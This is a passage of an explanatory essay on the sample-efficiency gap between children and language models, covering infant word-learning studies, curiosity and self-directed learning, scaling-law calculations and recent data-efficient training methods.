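A recording can't provide replies like these. Suppose a toddler points at a cow and says "doggy", and her father corrects her mistake by saying, "No, that's a cow." A network trained on the transcript also receives his sentence, but it may have predicted that the child would say "horse", and his reply doesn't address that prediction. Training does give the network a kind of correction by showing it which word came next in the transcript, but its predictions never change the conversation.

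*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* reports that reinforcement learning inspired by child development was not enough to make a small network a good conversational partner. This is weak evidence against the value of real parents, because reinforcement learning is a rough substitute for adults who understand what a child is trying to say and can give her what she wants. The tests on recordings therefore do not rule out that responsive adults greatly reduce the amount of data children need.

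### Babies whom adults rarely address

If children depended on large amounts of tailored conversation, those who got little of it should learn much more slowly. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested this in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where babies spend most of the day in a sling on their mother's back. According to one estimate, Tseltal children under three are spoken to for 3.6 minutes an hour, less than a third as much as children in the United States and Canada. They also hear 21 minutes an hour of speech between other people.

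Another study found an even larger difference. Toddlers in Chicago heard 605 utterances an hour addressed to them, compared with 55 for toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village. Yet reports from very different communities suggest that children reach basic language milestones at similar ages.

Foushee and Srinivasan showed 21 Tseltal babies, aged 5 to 15 months, pairs of pictures such as a baby and some corn. Each baby's mother named one of the pictures with her eyes closed. On average, the share of time babies spent looking at a picture was about 12 percentage points higher when their mother named it than when she named the other one. American babies had scored similarly in an earlier study, although Foushee and Srinivasan did not design their study to compare the two groups.

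They also tested respectful greeting terms, which adults never use to a baby. Of 15 babies with usable results, 11 looked more at the right face when they heard the term, but the average across babies was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which could include more of the trials, found a clear effect. The evidence that babies know common nouns despite hearing little direct speech is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learned the greetings by overhearing.

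Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that the amount of speech addressed to children predicts how fast their vocabulary grows, and that no study has found the same for the amount they can overhear. The Tseltal babies may have learned the nouns from the few minutes an hour that people spent talking to them. If so, a little direct speech is enough, and if they learned by overhearing instead, speech doesn't have to be tailored to them. Either way, early word learning doesn't require a constant supply of specially adapted talk.

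The babies' input does have some advantages. From the sling, they can hear almost all their mother's conversations at close range and often see who she is talking to. Greetings are loud and frequent, with a distinctive melody. But nobody arranges these conversations as lessons, so the babies have to pick out what to learn from them.

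## Does directing their own learning make children faster?

Although a Tseltal baby in a sling can't control what her mother talks about, she can choose what to listen to, and within a year or so she can point at something and get an answer. A language model in pretraining can't choose which text to learn from or ask about it. If children choose well, they may need less data because they skip what they already know and what they can't yet follow. Self-directed learning would then explain some of their sample efficiency, and the mechanism that controls it would be a good candidate for the missing architectural feature.

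### A built-in controller

The most explicit proposal for such a mechanism comes from Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, in the March 2026 paper that compared AI training with a toddler exploring a toy. Their design has three parts:

- System A learns by observing. It finds patterns in what the senses take in and predicts what will come next.
- System B learns by acting. It tries things out and repeats whatever works.
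- System M, for "meta-control", selects which of the two is active, what data each receives, and whether each is learning or only using what it has learned.

System M monitors a few simple signals instead of processing sights and sounds itself. These include how wrong System A's predictions are, how uncertain System A is, tiredness, pain, and the output of inborn detectors for things like a face looking straight at the child. Depending on these signals, System M opens and closes connections among the two learning systems, the senses and a memory of past events. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control software of a computer network, which sets the routes for data but doesn't handle the data. They suggest that evolution fixed its basic rules, while Systems A and B go on learning throughout life.

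In the example of the toddler with the lever-operated box, System B is active at first, but shaking and pulling don't open the lid, so System M registers a lack of progress. When the other child reaches for the box, System M switches the toddler from acting to watching. The other child presses the lever and the lid opens, which System A had not predicted. The large error prompts System M to strengthen learning and store the event in memory. System M then passes the new prediction, that pressing the lever opens the lid, to System B as a goal. System B still has to work out which of the toddler's own hand movements will open the lid, because the toddler has only seen someone else's hand do it. During sleep, System M shuts off the senses and muscles and replays the event, so Systems A and B can learn from it again.

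When a company trains a language model, its engineers do System M's job, which is why Dupoux and colleagues call the learning "outsourced". They say current AI lacks three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing its own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well it is doing. Some programs already have parts of these abilities. Some reinforcement-learning programs replay their most surprising experiences more often, and some language models have learned when to answer at once and when to reason at length. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this work but point out that no system combines all the parts.

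Their own design is a blueprint that nobody has built or tested. They propose to develop System M by simulated evolution, in which each artificial learner lives a full simulated life and the results shape the starting point of the next generation. Each life would be a single data point, so the process might need millions of them. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. The proposal describes how a learner could direct itself but includes no measurement of how much data that would save.

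### Ten questions or 1,500

A guessing game shows how large the saving could be. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the learner has to find it from answers to questions like "Is it higher than 500?" A learner who chooses the questions can halve the remaining range each time, so ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Now suppose that a computer picks the number in each question at random. If the secret number is 637, the learner can't be certain of it until two particular questions have come up, "Is it higher than 636?" and "Is it higher than 637?" The average wait for both is:

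1,000/2 + 1,000/1 = 1,500 questions

The first term is the average wait for either of the two questions, and the second is the wait for the other one. After ten random questions, about 170 numbers would typically still be possible.

The advantage grows with the size of the problem. With a million possible numbers, the learner who chooses the questions needs 20, while the learner who doesn't needs about 1.5 million, or 75,000 times as many. So self-direction could in principle account for a data gap as large as the one between children and language models.

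But how much data a learner saves by choosing its questions depends on which questions it can ask. If it can only ask questions like "Is it 637?", going through the numbers in order takes about 500 questions on average, while asking at random, with repeats, takes about 1,000. Choosing then saves only half the data, because each wrong guess rules out just one number. A learner also has to know what the possibilities are before it can divide them in half. For example, a baby who has not yet discovered that sentences have grammar can't ask for the sentence that would decide between two grammars.

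### What babies look at and reach for

Babies can still avoid wasting time on things they can learn little from. In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin showed 42 babies aged seven and eight months animations of a patterned box that opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. Each animation ran until the baby looked away for a full second.

The researchers measured how surprising each opening was by the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also how a language model's prediction penalty is calculated, but they expressed it in bits. They got the probability from an ideal learner that starts with even odds and counts what has happened so far. If the toy has been in the box ten times out of ten, this learner gives it an 11 in 12 chance of being there next time. Seeing the toy again would carry 0.13 bits of surprise, and finding the box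 empty would carry 3.6 bits.

Babies were most likely to look away when an opening was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when the surprise was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a 42% chance. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was much larger in a second experiment with 30 babies and three boxes. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reviews similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults. A preference like this would create a curriculum without a teacher, since a sequence that is too hard at first becomes moderately surprising once the baby has learned part of it. However, Kidd and colleagues measured only attention and didn't test whether the preference helped the babies learn.

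Surprise seems to help babies learn about objects. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) studied 110 babies aged 11 months. Some saw a toy do something apparently impossible, such as pass through a solid wall, while others saw a nearly identical event in which the toy behaved normally. Those who saw the apparently impossible event were better at learning something new about the toy, and chose to explore it rather than an unfamiliar one. Smithsonian Magazine reports that babies banged the toy that had seemed to pass through a wall, as if testing whether it was solid, and picked up and dropped the one that had seemed to float, as if testing whether it would fall.

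Babies also investigate unlikely events that break no law of physics. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which an adult appeared to draw balls at random from two boxes, each holding balls of many colours. The balls drawn from one box were all the same colour, which would be very unlikely by chance. When 13-month-olds were later free to explore, they spent more time touching that box and reaching into it.

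These results seem to conflict with the finding that babies look away from very surprising events. The results may differ because a baby can investigate a strange toy by picking it up, but can only watch an erratic sequence on a screen. A strange toy also violates a specific expectation, which the baby can then test.

By their first birthday, babies can also ask for information by pointing. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* (2025) describes a study in which 12-month-olds pointed more when an adult responded with new information about an object than when the adult only shared their interest. In a 2012 study by Katarina Begus and Victoria Southgate, 16-month-olds pointed less at new objects after the adult with them had called familiar things by the wrong names.

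### Does choosing help?

Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014), in *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, tested whether babies learn more from an answer they have asked for. An experimenter held up two new objects and waited until a 16-month-old pointed to one. The experimenter then demonstrated a use for either that object or the other one, such as brushing her hair with it. Ten minutes later, the 16 babies copied 40.6% of the actions shown with objects they had pointed to, but 12.5% of those shown with the other objects. They had watched both kinds of demonstration almost equally closely.

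Ignoring a baby's request might have put the baby off learning, so Begus and colleagues ran a second experiment. One group always saw a demonstration with the object they had chosen, and another group saw single objects with no choice. The first group copied 26.0% of the actions (16 actions) and the second 12.2% (8 actions). This suggests that answering a baby's request roughly doubles what the baby remembers, though the numbers are small.

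A baby who points has both made a choice and shown interest, and either could explain the benefit. To study the effect of choosing, researchers often pair each child who chooses with another who gets the same lessons without choosing them. If the children who chose learn more, the lessons themselves can't be the reason.

Studies with older children have mostly found that they benefit from controlling their own learning. *Word learning from a tablet app* (Ackermann, Lo and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which children aged six to eight remembered more from a simple game when they controlled it, and still remembered more a week later. In another, children aged three to five learned the names of 15 toys. Those who chose the order did better, but only in the earlier and easier parts of the test.

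Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite with younger children, 130 German speakers from about two to four years old. In each of four rounds, a child in the active group tapped one of two unfamiliar objects and heard its name five times. A partner of similar age saw and heard the same thing without tapping. When tested later, the children who had only watched identified more of the objects. A second experiment with 32 Malay-speaking children had the same result when the children answered by tapping, but showed no difference in where they looked when they heard the names. Making choices may therefore have interfered with the children's performance on the test rather than with their learning.

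The largest study of babies, *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025), found no effect either way. It used eye tracking instead of tapping. The 75 infants, aged 20 to 23 months, saw a screen with four unfamiliar objects. In one group, when an infant looked at an object for 0.7 seconds, the object grew larger and the infant heard its name three times. A second group saw sequences that infants in the first group had chosen, and a third saw the objects in random order.

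At the test, infants in every group looked more at an object after hearing its name:

| Who chose the order | Increase in the share of looking at the named object |
|---|---|
| The infant | 8.5 percentage points |
| Another infant | 9.8 percentage points |
| Nobody (random order) | 8.0 percentage points |

The results were about eight times as likely if choosing makes no difference as they were if it does. That is slightly below the threshold of ten that Bazhydai and colleagues had set in advance for strong evidence.

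Choosing may have failed to help because all four objects were equally unfamiliar, and an infant who learns that one is a "teebu" learns almost nothing about the other three. The task was like the guessing game in which each question rules out only one number. Children should gain more when some lessons are much more informative than others, as when a toddler can investigate the one toy that behaved strangely. The experiments also lasted only minutes, so they can't show how years of slightly better choices might add up. For now, the best direct evidence in babies is one small study that found a twofold or threefold benefit and a larger one that found none.

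### The same video, hundreds of times

The essayist Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, accepts that self-direction could in theory account for the whole data gap, but he objects that children don't choose what to do the way an efficient learner would. They watch the same video hundreds of times. When they explore a computer game, they seem to act largely at random, and an adult would learn it much faster. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making the video game character Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound effects hilarious. He asks what his brain could have learned from the 5,000th repetition.

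Bazhydai and colleagues saw something similar when they piloted their experiment. The 29 infants could choose freely among four objects, but on average they chose only 1.72 of them, often picking the same one several times in a row. Because this left most of the words unheard, the researchers changed the program so that infants couldn't choose the same object twice in a row. The final experiment therefore tested a somewhat restricted kind of choice.

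Some repetition helps children learn. In 2011, Jessica Horst and colleagues read three-year-olds stories containing invented names. Some children heard the same stories repeatedly, while others heard different stories in which the names came up equally often. The first group learned more of the names. A child who already knows the plot can presumably pay more attention to an unfamiliar word, and young children forget words quickly enough to need reminders. These are good reasons for watching a video a tenth time, but weak ones for watching it a three-hundredth time. Children also watch videos for comfort and fun, so not every choice has to help them learn.

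The psychologist Alison Gopnik defends haphazard exploration. Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, such as trying a new dish that may be better, and exploiting what it already knows, such as ordering a favourite. Gopnik argues that childhood evolved to handle this trade-off. Adults provide food and protection, so children can try things that don't work out, and they exploit what they have learned once they grow up. She compares development to a computer search that starts with large random jumps and makes smaller ones as it settles on an answer.

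On this view, children should sometimes find answers that adults miss. Gopnik reports in *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do* (Scientific American, 2017) that children were better than adults at some kinds of creative inference. Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested exploration more directly in 2022 with a game in which some choices won rewards and others lost them. Players who avoided everything that looked like an earlier loss never discovered the real rule. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the rule better, even though they expected to lose rewards by exploring.

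Gopnik's account answers the criticism that children explore badly, but it doesn't explain why they need little data. The children in the game learned the rule by trying more things than the adults did, and they lost rewards by doing so. Broad exploration can keep a learner from settling too early on the wrong idea, but it usually takes extra data.

Much early learning also involves little choice. Babies hear speech and watch objects for months before they can crawl or point, and other people choose nearly all the words they hear. Dupoux and colleagues reply that even newborns influence what they take in, because they turn towards faces and voices. Attention can make a large difference. Frank and colleagues found a tenfold saving on object names, but a commercial AI model made the choices in that case. Aw and colleagues' video network learned a great deal without choosing anything.

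### Curious programs

Engineers have tried giving machines a simple form of curiosity. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues built a program that tried to predict the results of its own actions and received a reward whenever it was wrong. The reward encouraged it to go where it still had something to learn. With no points for progress, it learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

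Curiosity helps most in games that rarely give rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, so a program that learns only from points gets little feedback. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a program for reaching unfamiliar scenes. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without the curiosity reward and 4,753 for people.

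But the program saw nearly 2 billion frames of the game, which is about 380 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Curiosity helped the program find rewards it would otherwise have missed, but it still learned very slowly. The program in Dubey and colleagues' study also had a curiosity reward, and on a simple game it needed over a thousand times as many key presses as people did.

Rewarding a program for surprise can also make it spend time on things it can't learn from. Burda and others put a virtual television in a maze and let the program change the channel. The next picture was always unpredictable, so changing channels kept earning rewards, and the program took much longer to reach its goal. Some researchers therefore reward a program for improving its predictions rather than for making errors. The babies' preference for moderate surprise would protect them from the same problem,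 since they tend to look away from events they can't predict.

These programs have usually combined curiosity with an ordinary learning method, and some newer ones also plan with a learned world model. So the results show that a reward for novelty alone doesn't make a learner as efficient as a child, but they don't rule out a much better kind of self-direction.

### A million words of practice

Experiments have tested what happens when a language model can act and get feedback. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks on up to 90 million words from the BabyLM collection, then had them write stories that all began with the same fairy-tale opening. A larger language model, acting as a teacher, scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring stories more likely.

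A network that read 90 million words and then took in a million more during this practice scored higher than one that read 500 million words without practice. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of prediction.

That is an impressive ratio, but it exaggerates the saving in several ways:

- The 500 million words were more than five passes through the same 90 million, so the extra reading was all repetition.
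- The million words leave out what the network wrote. It produced 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each, or as many as 33 million tokens.
- The model that judged the final stories had also given the rewards, so the network may partly have learned that judge's tastes.
- The teacher had itself learned from far more text than any child hears. (Human parents know a lot too, but they learned it from a human amount of language.)

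The practice also did little for other skills. It raised the score for keeping track of people and objects from 30.3% to 33.1% in a network that had read 900 million words, but barely changed most of that network's other results. A network that had read only 20 million words gained almost nothing, presumably because it wrote too badly for the scores to guide it. Feedback seems to work best once a learner already has a good deal of language, so it doesn't explain how a child gets that far on so few words.

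The network didn't direct its own learning either, because the researchers chose the task, the opening and the reward. The experiment therefore shows the value of practice with feedback, not of choosing one's own lessons. Such practice is more like having responsive adults than having a System M.

### Rewards as evolution's contribution

Adam Marblestone was one of the researchers who proposed in 2016 that the brain has many changing objectives. He thinks AI researchers have looked for the brain's advantage in the wrong place, and he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that they have paid too little attention to what the brain's learning aims at. A baby might first get an internal reward for looking at faces, and later for copying what people do. Together, these signals would form an inborn curriculum. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of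 Neuroscience*, he argues that AI research has made much more progress on architectures and learning rules than on training signals.

If he is right, the missing feature is architectural only in the broad sense.

Genes can't list everything worth caring about. A person can be ashamed of saying something foolish on a podcast, for example, but podcasts are too recent to have shaped human genes. Marblestone's explanation draws on Byrnes's work. Older parts of the brain respond to crude signs, such as a small dark thing scuttling towards the body, and make a person flinch. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch and can use everything the person knows to do so. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to set off the reaction. A short inborn rule can therefore come to cover situations that never arose during human evolution, and the reactions it produces can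 guide further learning.

In the discussion below his essay *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes says that people's advantages over language models don't come from their reward functions, and that quite a simple reward would be enough for an AI far more capable than people. He argues in the essay that rewards matter because they determine what a learner ends up trying to do. If AlphaZero's designers had rewarded it for losing, it would have become very good at losing.

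His AlphaZero example supports the distinction. A version that learned to lose would probably need about as many practice games as one that learned to win, so changing the goal doesn't by itself make learning faster. But Marblestone's signals are supposed to steer a baby's attention from month to month as well as set a final goal, and a baby drawn to faces gets many more chances to learn about people. To find out how much this reduces the data needed, researchers would have to train identical networks with and without such a schedule of rewards. Nobody has done this with anything like the full set of signals Marblestone imagines, and he describes the idea as a hunch.

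## Would bigger networks or more computation close the gap?

Marblestone looks for the brain's advantage in its rewards, but children may need less data simply because their brains are larger than today's networks and do more computation on each experience. Samuel Knoche, whose essay Byrnes was answering when he discussed driving, argues this in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026). He attributes part of the gap to children's earlier learning and richer input. He expects engineers to close most of the rest with familiar methods, using more computation for each example.

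### A large brain and a short life

A company with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger network or on more training text. Companies have tended to choose smaller networks and more text, because text has been cheap and every extra weight makes a model more expensive to run. Knoche argues that animals evolved under the opposite constraint. An animal can gather only so much experience in its life, but it can support more synapses if it eats enough.

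Knoche estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses and compares it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 15 times larger. The difference is far greater for driving. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, or one weight for every 4,700 synapses in the driver's brain. Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned simulators, so Knoche thinks size is probably the main reason the systems still need so many miles of driving.

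Nobody knows how many weights a synapse is worth. In one study, researchers needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell from the cortex, which suggests that a synapse may be worth more than one weight. Byrnes replies that much of this detail may do nothing useful. Engineers can describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, but in a computer it only needs to be on or off. Gwern points out that GPT-3 had roughly a thousandth as many weights as a brain has synapses. If each synapse were also worth many weights, GPT-3 should have known less than a hundred-thousandth as much as a person, which he finds hard to believe. He thinks a thousandth is more plausible, but in that case the brain would be using its extra capacity very wastefully.

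### The most that size could save

Larger networks do learn more from each token, and a scaling law predicts how much more. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average prediction penalty on new text.
- E is the penalty that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
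- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- A and a describe how much penalty a small network adds and how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for a shortage of data.

The last two terms are added together, so a huge network can remove the penalty for small size but not the penalty for too little training data. We can therefore calculate the most data that increasing the network's size could save.

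Start with a compute-optimal network, which has the lowest penalty possible for a given amount of computation. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a network with 1% more weights has to train on 1% less text. At the best balance, the benefit of the first change equals the cost of the second:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The avoidable part of the penalty is then:

A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

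Now let N grow without limit. The term A/N^a falls to zero, and the network reaches the same penalty with a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on the two exponents. In the 2022 fit, a was 0.3392 and b was 0.2849, which gives a saving of 1.840^3.51, or about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that this fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. Using 240 data points recovered from a published graph, they got exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which reduce the saving to about 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the original advice on balancing size and data, so the correction doesn't undermine the general approach.

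Patel does the same calculation, gets a factor of about 10, and compares that with a data gap of thousands to millions. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". A network only as large as the brain would save even less data. With the 2024 exponents, making a compute-optimal network 15 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of 3.9.

A 20-year-old who reads a lot has taken in 400 million words, or about 520 million tokens. According to the 2024 fit, an infinitely large network trained on that many tokens would predict text about as well as a model with 150 million weights, very small by current standards, trained on 3.7 billion tokens.

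A bigger network can save much more data if the original is too small for the data it trains on. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train the models they release at the compute-optimal ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 2024 fit, its small size adds 0.173 to its penalty, while its limited data adds only 0.032. An infinitely large network could match it with about 90 billion tokens, 166 times fewer. This supports Knoche's point about small networks in cars. But 90 billion tokens is about 170 times what the well-read 20-year-old has taken in.

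### Where the formula may fail

All these calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their advice amounts to about 20 tokens per weight. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that takes in 520 million tokens has far more synapses than tokens, about 190,000 per token.

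Ordinary training seems to do worse than the formula predicts when the network is large for its data. Besiroglu and colleagues left five networks out of their main fit because the networks' penalties were unusually high, and these five had the fewest tokens per weight. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) also found that the formula's errors were largest where size and data were most unbalanced. They improved the formula by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power estimated from the results. This power cancels out of the calculation above, so the saving from unlimited size still depends only on a and b. Their exponents for two large sets of networks give savings of 2.7 and 7.7 times, so the improved formula doesn't support the idea that size alone closes the gap.

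The formula also assumes that developers have plenty of fresh text and go through it once, an assumption that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) attributes to classical scaling laws. Someone with little text and unlimited computation would train differently, and the scaling curve for that training could be much better.

The prediction penalty is also a flawed way to compare networks with people. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most tasks that require understanding. The formula estimates how much text one network needs to match another at prediction. A person who learns to reason well from 200 million words may never get a prediction penalty as low as a large model's, so we can't use the formula directly to estimate how much text a network would need to reason as well as that person.

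### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to train a model with less data is to use the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* summarises a 2023 study which found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of further passes falls quickly.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best result possible from 200 million tokens, roughly the amount of language Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. With standard training, more passes over the text and more weights eventually made the networks worse. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted accidental details of its training text.

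Much stronger weight decay fixed this problem. Weight decay is an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages the network from relying on such details. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger networks again did better, and extrapolating their results to unlimited size gave an estimated saving of 2.29 times.

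Kim and colleagues further reduced the training data needed by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. The networks make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out. Five networks of 1.4 billion weights each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size gave a factor of 5.17.

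The finished model doesn't have to be large to keep most of this benefit. The researchers had eight networks of 300 million weights each generate text, then trained one new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text from a single network made a successor of the same size better than the network that generated it, although the text contained no new information about the world. Similarly, a large brain could be useful for processing experience rather than for storing what it learns.

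In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training a network of 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and saved a copy of the network each time the rate reached its low point. Most copies also learned from the predictions of the one before. Combining the copies after a total of 960 passes through the data cut the amount of data needed by a factor of 12.9, as measured by the prediction penalty.

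Another approach is to write new versions of the training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each web page 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article, which made training 1.48 times as data-efficient. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. Splitting the original page into pieces and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The model that wrote the new text was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the benefit may have come from the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that this does not explain all of the benefit.

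Knoche describes a method from 2025 that depends less on outside help. Its designers found pairs of related documents in the training text, trained a network to write one from the other, and used it to produce extra documents for pretraining. Networks pretrained with these extra documents got up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. The designers used an outside model to find the pairs, but they trained the network that wrote the documents only on the original collection.

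Changing the architecture can also reduce the training data a model needs. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a network of 700 million weights that passes its input through some of its layers repeatedly. The network needed 233 billion tokens to match a standard design trained on 400 billion.

| Change | Source | Original training text | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited size with strong weight decay | Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million tokens | 2.3 times |
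| The same, plus unlimited ensembles | Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million tokens | 5.2 times |
| Many passes and linked ensembles | Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |
| Synthetic rewriting | Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Repeated layers | *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* | 400 billion tokens | 1.7 times |

Kim and colleagues found that ensembling and rewriting work well together. If the three largest independent savings in the table multiplied perfectly, which is optimistic, the combined saving would be about 40 times. That is a substantial gain from only a year or so of published work, but the 20-year-old in the earlier comparison has taken in tens of thousands of times less language than a leading model.

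The test scores show that a large gap remains. Mandal and colleagues' best system, trained on about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, answered 49% of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 68% on two-choice questions about how to do everyday physical tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

More computation may not help much further in practice. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the best possible result from a fixed collection of text can take too many sequential steps to be practical, and extra chips don't help when each step has to wait for the one before. These experiments also used small networks, with at most 1.5 billion weights, so the savings could be different for much larger ones. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that their savings would stay about the same with more text, at least up to the 1.6 billion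 tokens they tried.

The amount of data needed can fall further when a network has already had extensive training. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave a trained Llama model with 3 billion weights further training on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion. Part of this advantage came from using better settings than the original researchers had. Still, this experiment resembles a student learning a new subject more closely than training from random weights does.

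### Practising in a learned world

A network can also learn more from its experience by building a world model and using it to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. Knoche thinks this is one of the main things current language models lack. Their reinforcement learning usually rewards real attempts at a task, with no separate world model for planning. Companies have had little reason to change this for mathematics and programming, where running a program often takes less computation than predicting its result.

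Before each move, EfficientZero V2 picks a few possible actions and simulates what would follow from them, concentrating on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model, so it can learn something new from the same experience. After about two hours of play per game, it scored higher than people on 15 of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1. People still beat every program in the comparison on 9 of the games.

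Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a simulator of the building game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, about five months of a person's waking life. It then practised entirely inside this simulator, without playing the real game. When it was tested in the real game, it managed to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a row. Knoche reports that it did far better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. In a further test, the designers used all the video but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. The simulator still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions, much as a child might learn about tools mainly by watching.

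Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and had played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", he would still consider the full 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He argues that people can't practise in their heads on that scale, because someone replaying a memory is mostly ignoring what is in front of them, so replay takes the place of new experience. For the same reason, he thinks that rereading text several times matters little to the comparison between brains and machines.

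Sleep is an exception, since the brain can replay the day's events without missing anything. But a person who is awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8 would have to replay events at 2,000 times normal speed to turn each day's experience into a thousand days of practice. One reader of Knoche's essay suggested that people run unconscious simulations many orders of magnitude faster than real life, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

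The force of Byrnes's objection depends on whether the question is about machines or children. Imagined practice reduces the outside experience a machine needs, and EfficientZero V2 shows that it can be enough for a machine to become skilled at simple games with as little outside experience as a person. But it explains how children learn from so little only if they imagine on a comparable scale. His argument makes that doubtful, though nobody has measured how much unconscious simulation a brain does.

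Knoche agrees with Byrnes that language models lack a good way to learn and plan with a world model. As in their exchange about driving, they disagree about how unfamiliar the solution will be and how much computation it will take. Byrnes expects a discovery that would let a machine with a single gaming graphics card learn as well as a person. A separate world model connected to a planner would count as architectural even in the narrow sense, so Knoche's view that nothing major is missing means only that nothing unfamiliar is missing.

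### Is there a better learning rule than backpropagation?

The brain could also learn more from each example because it has a better way of changing its connections. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the startup Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build systems that need far less data. The company may replace gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, which relies on backpropagation. It estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

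The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation in its standard form. The algorithm sends error signals backwards through the network using the same connection strengths as the forward pass, but synapses mostly carry signals one way. It also requires separate phases for making a prediction and passing back the errors, with all the layers updating in step, and these requirements have no obvious counterpart in the brain.

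Researchers have therefore looked for learning rules that nerve cells could follow using nearby signals. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of another, and the network adjusts its activity until the prediction errors settle. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and its connections change according to the difference between the two states. Target propagation uses additional connections to compute what each layer should have produced.

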